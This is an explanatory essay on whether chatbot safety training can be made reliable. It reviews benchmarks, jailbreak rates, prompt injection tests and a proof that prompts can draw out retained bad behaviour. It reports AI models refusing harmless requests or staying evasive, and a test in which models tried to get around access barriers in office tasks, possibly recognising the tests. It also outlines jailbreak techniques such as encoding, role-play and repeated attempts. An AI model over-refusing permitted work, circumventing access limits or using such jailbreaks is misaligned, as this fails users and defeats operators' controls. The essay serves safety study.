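# Whether conversational AI can be made reliably safe through training and testing

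## What reliably safe behaviour in a chatbot would mean

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text how a piece of writing is likely to continue. People use chatbots for help with homework, contracts and medical worries, and a few ask for help with a crime or write during a personal crisis. Developers therefore train their models to decline or redirect harmful requests and to treat vulnerable users with care, and they publish tests of how well this works. Researchers disagree about how dependable such training can make a chatbot, partly because they define "dependable" differently.

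Three people ask a chatbot for a fake password-reset email. An office trainer wants one for a staff course, with the warning signs marked. A thief says he wants one to get into a neighbour's account. The third person asks for a convincing email that looks as if it came from a bank, and gives no reason. A well-behaved chatbot helps the trainer and refuses the thief. It gives the third person something in between, perhaps a sample with obvious flaws and a note on how to spot them. But the thief can leave out his reason too, and then the chatbot has only the wording of the request to judge by. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, traces misuse to this problem: generative AI "cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious instructions".

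Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, tested 20 language models on 115 sets of requests. Within each set, the task stayed the same and only the purpose changed. When models answered ambiguous requests in general terms and left out the procedure, an automated grader rated 58% of the answers unsafe, slightly more than when the models complied (52%). It rated 19% unsafe when the models first turned the request into a safer task and then helped with that.

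Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that its developer judges harmful. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives the example "How do I kill a Python process?", which contains the word "kill" but is about stopping a computer program. The test set in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) consists largely of safe prompts like this that contain alarming words, along with unsafe counterparts, often made by changing whatever made the original safe.

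A chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests but be useless, so its error rates on harmful and harmless requests have to be read together. *OR-Bench* (2024), the first large over-refusal benchmark, includes 80,000 prompts for catching over-refusal and 600 toxic ones for catching models that never refuse. It also calls refusal "a false binary", since a model can often help a little without helping with the harm. OpenAI has since built that middle option into its training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the shift from judging what the user intends to judging whether the answer is safe.

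### How a chatbot gets its behaviour

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, they feed a model billions or trillions of examples, most of them text from the internet. Each time the model predicts the next piece of text badly, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue a scam letter as well as a chemistry lecture, and nothing in pretraining has favoured declining a request over helping with it.

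Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case conversations with good answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model produces several answers to a prompt, people rate them, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. This stage needs more ratings than people could provide, so developers commonly train a second model to predict them. Developers use the same methods to train the model to refuse, by including well-phrased refusals among the example answers and giving low ratings to answers that assist with harm.

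An ordinary program rejects a wrong password because a programmer wrote code that makes it do so. A chatbot's refusals come instead from training, which makes some answers more likely and others less likely. The software usually picks each answer partly at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get two different replies. A chatbot trained to refuse requests for scam letters often remains able to write one, with a low probability of doing so.

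### The model and the system around it

GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Model-level safety is safe behaviour that the trained model produces by itself, without outside filters or account checks. A system-level safeguard is protection that the company adds around the model, such as usage monitoring, an identity check or a classifier (a separate, usually smaller, model that flags or blocks harmful inputs and outputs). Two products can use the same model and differ only in these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published report on tests, risks and safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. The public gets Fable, with extra blocks on risky biology and cybersecurity work, and vetted organisations get Mythos, with some of those blocks relaxed.

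A system prompt, the standing instructions a product gives the model before the user speaks, is hard to assign to either the model or the product, because the model produces the safe answer but only with the product's prompting. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with and without the claude.ai system prompt on harmful requests covering 16 policy areas and seven languages. The harmless response rate, the share of harmful requests to which the answer did not assist the harm, was 94.67% without the prompt and 99.53% with it. The prompt therefore cut failures about elevenfold, from 5.33% to 0.47%, before any of the company's classifiers or monitoring were applied. Over-refusal rose slightly, from 0% to 0.34%.

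By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an attempt to reduce flattery in an earlier model and concludes that system prompts have "a more limited impact" than changes in post-training. How well an instruction can replace training probably depends on the behaviour. Either way, a safety score means little unless readers know which configuration the testers used.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

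The most familiar meaning is a low average failure rate. Testers send a model a large set of harmful requests and count the bad answers. The leading chatbots have done well by this standard for some time. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its recent models were so close to perfect on its standard set of disallowed requests that the test was no longer informative.

A model that refuses plain harmful requests may still give in to a determined attacker. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to give help it was trained to withhold, whether by role-play, by a series of innocent-looking steps, or by software that rewords the request until something works. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across many harmful requests. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model than the ones with near-perfect scores on plain requests,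 refused only 59% of requests. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. Some of that gap may come from the tests themselves, because OpenAI generated the fixed attack prompts with programs instructed to defeat earlier models, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

A reliably safe chatbot would also be consistent across topics and users, and an average score can hide inconsistency. Uppaal and colleagues gave models each ambiguous request in five wordings with the same meaning. On average, only 53% of these sets got a safe answer every time, and 21% got an unsafe answer every time. In the remaining 25%, the safety of the answer changed with the wording, so two users asking the same question could be treated differently because they phrased it differently. Safety can also vary by topic. On deliberately difficult prompts, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.959 for self-harm and 0.822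 for harassment.

One of the clearest differences in measured safety is between single requests and whole conversations. On single harmful requests about child safety, Anthropic measured a harmless response rate of 99.90% for the bare Fable 5.1 model. When a simulated user tried to steer it step by step, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 84% of conversations, give or take six points. The extra chances to slip in a longer conversation cannot be the main explanation, because if each reply independently had a 99.90% chance of being harmless, a conversation would need about 174 replies for the figure to drop to 84%. The two tests are graded differently, which may account for part of the gap, and the rest presumably comes from the gradual approach. With the claude.ai system prompt, the model behaved appropriately in every conversation.

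Finally, a model that is safe on release may not stay safe after further training. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that their safeguards are easier to remove and that developers cannot recall a model after release. An open-weight chatbot could match the best closed one on every test at launch, and a week later someone could have fine-tuned a copy so that it no longer refuses any request. The launch scores, though accurate for the original model, would be of little help in judging that copy.

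### What a small failure rate adds up to

With its system prompt, Fable 5.1 has a failure rate close to 0.5%, so a million harmful requests would produce about 5,000 failures. This does not predict how often a real product would fail, since test prompts are not a sample of what users send. The failures also would not all be serious, since Anthropic grades this test conservatively. Many of the failures without the system prompt were mild. In one, the model declined to name a drug dose but described how to make an injection safer.

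For a single persistent user the sum is different. If every attempt carries the same 0.5% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is 0.995^*k*, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.995^*k*.

That comes to 39% after 100 tries and 92% after 500. The user passes even odds at the 139th.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small, older open-weight model, without using a jailbreak. When they made each request once, their main grader counted none of the answers as harmful help. They then made each request 100 times in the same words, at an ordinary randomness setting, and the grader counted at least one answer as harmful help for half of the requests. By a cruder check, which only looks for stock phrases of refusal, the figure was 100%. Some of the outputs were incoherent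 or off topic, so even the lower figure should be treated with some caution. Still, a single refusal from such a model is clearly weak evidence that it will refuse again.

Real attempts depart from the formula, first of all because requests differ in difficulty. Here are three imaginary chatbots with the same average failure rate of 0.5%, and the share of harmful requests on which each would fail at least once:

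| Attempts per request | Every request has a 0.5% chance | A tenth of requests have a 5% chance, the rest none | One request in 200 always works, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 39% | 9.9% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 92% | 10% | 0.5% |

A test that asks each question once cannot distinguish these chatbots. If the odds stay fixed from one try to the next, then for a given average, uneven difficulty can only make the overall figure lower than the simple formula gives.

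Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in measured data. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, they analysed repeated attacks with 159 harmful prompts on several leading models of the time. For each prompt, the attacker's remaining chance of failure shrank exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all the prompts, success rose far more slowly, along a power law, because a small fraction of prompts had a tiny chance of working on any one try. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every prompt eventually worked on it within the number of tries allowed, so no resistant prompts slowed the average. For the other models, resistance to a few harmful requests is good news, but it offers no protection against the rest.

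The odds also change from one attempt to the next. A serious attacker reads the refusal and changes approach, so a later attempt may have a better chance than the first. OpenAI tests for this with automated attackers that adjust their strategy over several turns, and gives the model credit only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n* attempts. OpenAI can also see attempts as they arrive, and it trained Astra to refuse more readily when an account carries a high-risk flag, which should make the hundredth attempt harder than the first. The true figure for a particular person and goal could therefore be well above or well below 39%.

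### Where the disagreement lies

Some people think training can make chatbots reliably safe, because failure rates have been falling and better methods should reduce them further. Others think no trained model can withstand every prompt, however well it performs on average. GAO cites NIST, the US standards institute, among those who have found that no AI system can be fully secured. A third view is that safety has to come from the whole deployed system, with filters, monitoring and account checks arranged so that an attacker must defeat several of them at once.

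These views overlap. Someone who thinks every model can be broken has an obvious reason to want safeguards around it, and developers who put great effort into training, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also run classifiers. The disputes are over narrower questions, such as how much effort a jailbreak takes. The fact that a model can be broken may matter little in practice if doing so takes an expert several weeks, but good average behaviour is little reassurance if an amateur can do it in an afternoon. Other questions are whether good behaviour carries over to topics and languages that developers did not train for, and whether safety training changes what a model can do or only what it tends to do, since further training may easily reverse a tendency. Testing is also disputed. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across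 settings. All of this work takes time and money, which companies racing to release the next model may be reluctant to spend.

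## The case that training can make chatbots reliably safe

People who expect training to make chatbots safe attribute failures to flaws in training. When a chatbot helps a thief, they say, its training rewarded the wrong thing or left something out, and a better method can fix that. Their main evidence is that since 2022 developers have repeatedly found faults in their safety training and changed the method to remove them. Some of them have ambitious goals. OpenAI runs monitors that can stop its newest model from taking unauthorised actions, and it wants future models to behave so well that "these safeguards are never triggered".

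Few proponents of this view expect perfection. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built with deep learning, the technique behind all current chatbots. A more defensible version of the view is that training can make failures rare and mild enough, even under pressure, for people to depend on the model.

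### Human ratings and the evasive assistant

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early form of safety training at Anthropic. The team collected one set of human ratings by asking people to pick the more helpful of two answers. They collected a second set by having people try to bait the model into harmful answers and judge which reply was more harmless. They updated the model about once a week with fresh ratings, so weaknesses that raters found one week could be used in training the next. The training also improved the model's results on almost all the standard language tests they ran, which suggests that making a model safer does not have to make it less able.

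*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that, as a side effect of training on human ratings, an assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The raters had caused this by favoring evasive replies when a prompt was harmful. Optimists see this as a typical failure, because the training worked as designed but relied on bad ratings.

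Constitutional AI, the method in that second paper, replaces human ratings of harmlessness with about ten written principles, which the researchers call a constitution. They start with a model trained only to be helpful and give it a harmful prompt, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model complies. Using standard instructions, they ask it to say what is harmful about its answer and then to rewrite the answer accordingly. They may do this several times, each time with a principle drawn at random. They then fine-tune a pretrained model on the final rewrites.

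In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model acting as judge picks the one that better fits a principle. The researchers train a preference model on these choices and on human ratings of helpfulness, and this model scores answers during the rest of the training. People supplied no ratings for harmlessness, whereas earlier work had needed tens of thousands of human ratings.

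Crowdworkers compared the methods by choosing between answers from models with 52 billion parameters. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained on AI feedback were less harmful than those trained on human feedback. The workers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so the comparison favoured the quality that the new method was meant to produce. That preference was reasonable, but it makes the result a poor measure of safety alone.

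Bai and colleagues also tested whether a model could reliably judge answers. They used 438 pairs of answers. About half were new, harder pairs, added because models already picked the better answer in well over 90% of the older ones. When large models reasoned in writing before choosing, their accuracy came close to that of preference models trained on several hundred thousand human ratings. The 2022 scores matter little today, but the work's lasting idea was that developers can write down a standard and have one model apply it to another's answers.

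### Teaching the policy itself

Constitutional AI uses principles to select the better answers, but the model in training sees only the selected answers, not the principles. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) treats this as a fault because the model has to infer the rules from examples. Another problem it identifies is that earlier models had to answer immediately, even when a request was difficult.

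OpenAI's remedy was for models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. It first trained such a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then put the relevant part of its safety policy into the system prompt and collected the model's answers to safety-related requests, along with reasoning that referred to the policy, so nobody had to write example answers by hand. A judge model with access to the policy filtered out bad examples. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining examples, so the model had to learn what the policy said and how to apply it. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the reward model also had access to the policy.

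In OpenAI's published example, a user sends an encoded request for a way to take payments that the police cannot trace, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, OpenAI's o1 model decodes the request, identifies the trick, reviews the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. A model that had only learned to associate certain words with refusal would have had little basis for refusing, because none of those words appeared in the prompt.

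OpenAI reported that o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting jailbreaks while avoiding needless refusals. In a 2025 test, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests for help with non-violent crime. GPT-4o answered safely 93.7% of the time, while o3, a successor to o1 with the same kind of safety training, did so 98.5% of the time, failing about a quarter as often. The reasoning version of GPT-5 answered safely 99.5% of the time, but the fast version did so only 93.4% of the time, no better than GPT-4o. Both versions had the same newer style of safety training, so the time to reason may account for much of the difference, although the two models also differ in other ways.

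### Scoring the answer

Even with its policy training, o3 tended to either help fully or refuse outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes two requests to o3 for the same technical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which was slightly blunter. A person with bad intentions would only have needed to find the politer wording to get the details.

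To see why a refuse-or-comply reward encourages this, suppose that training includes many requests like the engineering exercise, with 70% labeled "harmless", 30% labeled "harmful", and nothing in the wording to tell them apart. The model receives a reward of 1 when its decision matches the label and 0 when it does not. Answering in full averages 0.7 and refusing averages 0.3, so the model learns to answer every request in full, including the 30% labeled "harmful". If the shares were reversed, it would learn to refuse everyone, including licensed pyrotechnicians.

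The safe-completions method gives each answer two scores between 0 and 1. The safety score, *s*, is 1 for an answer that fully respects the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for a minor or borderline one. The helpfulness score, *h*, can be high because the answer does what the user asked, or because it explains a refusal well and offers useful alternatives. The reward is the product:

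r = h × s.

Here is the pyrotechnics question under both rewards, with invented scores:

| Answer | Helpfulness *h* | Safety *s* | Safe-completions reward | Average refuse-or-comply reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| No specifications, but safety standards and where to find professional help | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3, if it counts as refusing |

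The answer in the last row now earns the highest reward, and the model does not have to infer who is asking. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, gave that type of answer, withholding the figures, recommending certified equipment and the manufacturer's data, and offering to draft a list of questions for suppliers.

Multiplying the two scores has a drawback that the researchers do not dwell on. An answer with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.7 scores 0.63, slightly more than the fully safe answer in the table. The paper's stated aim is to be as helpful as possible while strictly keeping to the policy, but under this formula an answer with a small violation can score higher if it is helpful enough. How often that happens depends on how harshly the judge marks borderline answers.

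The policy's test is now whether an answer would make harm materially easier, so the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work. But intent still matters, so if the user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information.

To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. It gave them about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and collected four answers to each. The safe-completions version was safer on dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It was about equally safe on the rest, though it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about crime and other illicit activity. OpenAI thinks those extra failures were probably mild, as one would expect if the model had learned to accept small violations in order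 to help.

Among safe answers to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. Adding a few sentences of safety advice to every refusal would be enough to produce most of that gain, because the scale gives a flat refusal 1 point and an answer with some safety advice 2.

The human evaluation is more convincing, because the reviewers never saw OpenAI's policy. Three to five of them judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completions model's answers safe, against 87% for its twin, and found its answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The gap between the finished products was slightly larger, with 90% of answers rated safe for GPT-5's reasoning version and 85% for o3. Reviewers therefore still considered about one answer in ten unsafe or borderline unsafe, which is far from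 dependable even though the prompts were harder than everyday ones.

The failures became milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, a grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. A developer who cannot prevent every failure would want this improvement, which a simple count of refusals would miss.

Other researchers are also moving away from bare refusals, though they disagree about how far to go. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes refusal-based safety as potentially shallow and brittle, yet its method doesn't change which requests a model refuses. It tries to make the responses to those requests more explanatory and constructive.

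### Training against attackers

In adversarial training, people or programs search for prompts that make a model respond unsafely, and developers train the model to respond safely to them. OpenAI has automated much of the search with attacker models, including one called GPT-Red. The training also has to keep the model helpful on legitimate requests, or the model would learn to refuse anything unusual.

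By the summer of 2026 OpenAI needed something of the sort. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks over several turns about as well as its recent predecessors. Two months later the company tested its models on a fixed set of attack prompts and reported the share that each refused, without any outside safeguards:

| Topic of the attacks | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
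|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% |

OpenAI credits its robustness training for Astra's results, and the last column offers some support. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later in September, was about as capable at cyberattacks as GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests, but it refused far more of the attacks on every topic. If resistance came mainly from capability, the two models' refusal rates should have been much closer. The comparison is rough, because the models differ in more than safety training.

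The jump is large partly because the prompts were designed to beat earlier models. *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, says Astra gets to "move last".

Astra can't just have memorised the attacks in its training, because half the prompts in each test came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training data. Even if all of Astra's failures on high-risk biology fell in that half, it would still have refused 94.6% of the unfamiliar attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, refused only 5.8% of all the biology prompts, so it can't have refused more than 11.6% of the unfamiliar ones. For cybersecurity, the same calculation shows only that Astra refused at least 83% of the unfamiliar attacks, and it sets no useful limit on the older model's score.

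OpenAI's tests with attackers that adapt over several turns avoid part of the problem. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training as well, and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained against. Astra resisted them better than earlier models did. The LessWrong review accepts this but says Astra's worst-case success rate is still far from 100%. It predicts that anyone determined enough will get through, though outside monitoring might notice them. The optimists' case depends heavily on how much expert time that would take.

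Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make safeguards fail), has provided one useful outside check on this style of training. It tested resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads during a task, such as a web page or an email, in the hope that the model will obey them. Using 1,810 attacks from its own collection, Gray Swan estimated that attackers with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own prompt injection tests, Astra's rate of successful defence was 99.79%, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which means about 18 times fewer failures.

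That is about a threefold improvement. Counting 15 attempts together does not explain why it is so much smaller, because if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, those figures would imply failure rates of about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt, a ratio of 3.5. A developer's own attacks may resemble its training more than an outsider's do. The version of Astra that Gray Swan tested also had its safeguards on, so training may not account for all of the improvement.

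### The cost in harmless refusals

OpenAI suspects that GPT-6 Luna, the smallest GPT-6 model, scores well on jailbreak tests partly because it tends to refuse requests in general. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra responds more safely to unsafe requests than GPT-5.6 Sol does, while refusing fewer harmless ones.

That may well be right on average, but biology is an exception. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's failures fell from 5.7% to 0.2% on severe biology requests and from 8.9% to 3.0% on dual-use ones, while its refusals of harmless biology requests doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. Astra still did better on all three measures than the older GPT-5.5, which refused 8.3% of the harmless requests.

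SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found a steeper trade-off when it tested Astra with safeguards on. The refusal rate rose from 66.2% to 82.9% for requests that SecureBio thought should be refused, and from 1% to 4.7% for harmless ones. A biologist might well notice the extra refusals. Someone with bad intentions would also be refused more often, but would still get an answer to about one in six of the requests that SecureBio thought should be refused. SecureBio had cautioned in its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that such answers vary widely in how risky they are.

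Astra had a smaller decline in cybersecurity, where its average safety score in ordinary chats fell from 0.983 to 0.970 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score in the more realistic of two simulated working environments rose from 0.985 to 0.997. An improvement in the overall balance can hide declines on particular topics.

### Patches and reasons

The obvious objection is that developers fix only the weaknesses they know about. In 2025 OpenAI's best models resisted more than 98% of known jailbreaks. A year later its own attackers produced a set of biology prompts that GPT-5.5 refused only about 12% of the time. Those prompts were designed to beat models like it, but a real attacker's would be too. A high score against known attacks apparently does little to predict how a model will handle new ones.

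The evidence that old problems return in newer models is weaker than it looks. On OpenAI's difficult test conversations about extremism, GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 all scored a perfect 1.000, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.925 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.962. But all these scores fit a test with just 53 conversations, in which case GPT-5.5's drop amounts to four bad answers. OpenAI also replayed a much larger sample of real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol writing the last reply, and predicted about the same rate of violations as for GPT-5.5. For harassment, it predicted roughly 8.6 violations per 100,000 replies, so optimists can fairly say that failures are already rare in everyday use.

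Proponents' main answer to the patching objection is that a model can learn the reasons behind its rules. A model that understands why the listed requests are dangerous might recognise a dangerous request that nobody thought to list. OpenAI says that deliberative alignment generalised strongly to safety situations outside the training data. Anthropic has replaced a short list of principles with a long constitution that describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have, and explains why.

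OpenAI did something similar with Astra. The company publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and had Astra work through a large and varied set of realistic examples of the spec's principles. It also trained the model on specific difficulties, such as responding to signs of a mental-health problem. OpenAI wanted to develop "judgment that generalizes to new situations".

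There is some evidence that what Astra learned in training partly carried over to unfamiliar situations. After the training was complete, OpenAI built a test in which a model doing office work runs into a barrier, such as a message denying it access. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to find a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. The test covers the model's own conduct, not its response to harmful requests from users. Astra may also have recognised some of the tests as tests, which would make its good behaviour less informative.

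Another reply is that models may have fewer separate weaknesses than the variety of jailbreaks suggests. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (Kang, Dabas and colleagues, 2026) examined the activity inside a model as it begins its answer, the point at which refusal is largely determined. Families of jailbreaks that read very differently produced overlapping patterns of activity. The researchers then chose training attacks to cover a wide range of these patterns rather than of wordings, and the model became robust with fewer examples. If large commercial models work the same way, training against one attack should also make related attacks less effective, which would help explain Astra's success against unfamiliar attackers. It would not show that the training had changed anything deep in the model.

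None of these results shows whether the gains came from teaching the model reasons or from giving it examples. Astra was trained on both, so its gains could come from either, and OpenAI compared o1 with models that differed from it in many other respects. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model on the same requests and answers, include the policy's reasoning for only one of them, and then test both with types of attack that were not used in training. OpenAI's test of safe-completions had roughly that design, but it varied the reward instead of the reasoning. Its human reviewers found a safety gain of three percentage points, far smaller than the gains from one released model to the next.

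## The case that no trained model can resist every prompt

Some researchers doubt that developers will ever find and train away every weakness in a chatbot. They think jailbreaks result from the way developers build chatbots, so fixing some will always leave others. A few have tried to prove this mathematically. Their arguments apply to models that stay useful, not ones that refuse everything, and depend on assumptions about what a useful model retains after safety training.

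### Two ways that safety training fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced jailbreaks to two causes, one of which it called competing objectives. Training rewards a model for following instructions and continuing text plausibly, as well as for being safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. A thief who wants a fake bank email might add harmless-looking style rules that any normal refusal would break. A model trained heavily to follow instructions tends to keep to the rules. Once it has begun a cooperative answer, it is unlikely to switch abruptly to a refusal, because such switches are rare in the text it learned from.

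The other cause, mismatched generalisation, is that a model's abilities cover more kinds of input than its safety training does. A model can learn from web pages how to read a code and follow instructions written in it. If nearly all its examples of refusal were in plain language, the thief may get an answer by putting his request in code.

The researchers tested both ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two of the leading models of early 2023. An attack that added style rules discouraging refusal got GPT-4 to comply with a quarter of 32 harmful requests. When the researchers reversed the rules, GPT-4 complied with none. This is good evidence that the conflict between instructions caused the failures, rather than the extra text itself. The clearest evidence of mismatched generalisation came from requests written in a simple text encoding. GPT-4, which could read the encoded requests, complied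 with 34% of them, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, mostly because it couldn't read them.

Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve either problem. A larger model has more skills for safety training to cover. They argued that the conflict between objectives comes from what developers reward, which model size doesn't change. Training against particular attacks also had limits. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but was still vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

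None of this proves that safe training is impossible. The paper attributes the problem to existing methods, and suggests bringing human values into pretraining and making safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. OpenAI's o1 is a step towards the second suggestion, since it used the same skill to decode a disguised request and to recognise the trick, and then refused.

*RAPO* (2026) gives a simple mathematical reason why reasoning first should help. It treats a complicated prompt as the average of one harmful idea and *k* harmless ones. If the harmful idea alone produces a refusal signal of strength δ, the whole prompt produces only δ/(*k* + 1), so nine harmless ideas cut the signal to a tenth. A model that first works out what the user wants can judge the harmful idea at full strength. The mathematics is too crude to predict real behaviour, though, because it sets the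 threshold for refusal at δ. A single harmless addition would then get any request through, and current chatbots are clearly not that fragile.

The two causes proposed by Wei and colleagues are still a prominent explanation, though not a settled one. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models closed, so Wei and colleagues could confirm their account only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine several techniques that the model can resist individually.

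### A proof from Bayes' rule

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, went further. They proved that, under certain conditions, some prompt will bring out any bad behaviour that a model retains. They treat the model as a blend of two sources of text, one well behaved and one harmful. Before any prompt, the harmful component has a small weight *a*, so the probability of a piece of text is

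P(text) = *a* × P₋(text) + (1 − *a*) × P₊(text),

where P₋ is its probability under the harmful component and P₊ its probability under the well-behaved one. In this picture, safety training makes *a* smaller.

A prompt changes the weights. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new odds that the harmful component produces the next sentence:

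odds after the prompt = *a* / (1 − *a*) × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt).

A prompt that reads like the harmful component's own output raises these odds, because the well-behaved component would rarely have produced it.

The proof requires the two components to stay distinguishable. For each new sentence in text drawn from the harmful component, it considers the ratio of the sentence's probability under that component to its probability under the other, given all the preceding text. The natural logarithm of this ratio must average more than some fixed number β, however long the preceding text is. A prompt of *n* such sentences then typically multiplies the odds of the harmful component by at least e^(β*n*). At least one prompt of that length must do this, because such prompts do it on average.

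Suppose β is 1, so that each sentence multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. The harmful component's share of the next sentence then grows as follows:

| Sentences in the prompt | Starting weight of one in a million | Starting weight of one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000000001% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.000002% |
| 14 | 55% | 0.0001% |
| 18 | 98.5% | 0.007% |
| 28 | over 99.99% | 59% |
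| 32 | over 99.99% | 98.7% |

The odds become even after about ln(1/*a*) sentences, where *a* is the weight of the harmful component. If training cuts that weight from one in a million to one in a trillion, the number of sentences an attacker has to write only rises from about 14 to 28.

The theorem itself asks for more than even odds. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and guarantee a prompt that brings the model's average score to within ε of the harmful component's level, or below it. The prompt's length in sentences is

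(1/β) × (ln(1/*a*) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

With β at 1 and ε at 0.1, that comes to 18 sentences for the one-in-a-million model and 32 for the other. Showing the user only the best-behaved of several answers doesn't help much either, because choosing from 1,000 adds only ln 1,000 to the sum, or about seven sentences.

### Whether real models divide this way

The theorem requires the model to be a blend whose harmful component behaves badly after every possible prompt and stays recognisable sentence after sentence. This is much stricter than requiring a blend of any kind, because any model can easily be described as one, for example by sorting its training text into well-behaved and badly behaved sources. Wolf and colleagues had no natural way to extract the required component from a real model. As a substitute, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and used the copy's output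 as prompts for the original.

The original became disagreeable after about three sentences, and a standard safety prompt delayed the change by about one more sentence. For the behaviours they studied, the researchers estimated ln(1/*a*) at 18 to 30, which means a starting weight between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. They estimated β at 5 to 20, so each sentence multiplied the odds by at least 148. These figures are rough because the fine-tuned copy is not a true component of the original. The behaviours were also attitudes, such as disagreeableness and opposition to immigration. Helping with a weapon also requires knowledge, and may be much harder to bring out.

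The same experiments suggest that safety training may have a drawback. The estimated β was about five times as high for the chat model as for the base model, perhaps because training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour. If training cut *a* from one in a million to one in a trillion but raised β from 1 to 5, the prompt needed for even odds would shrink from 14 sentences to 6. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture.

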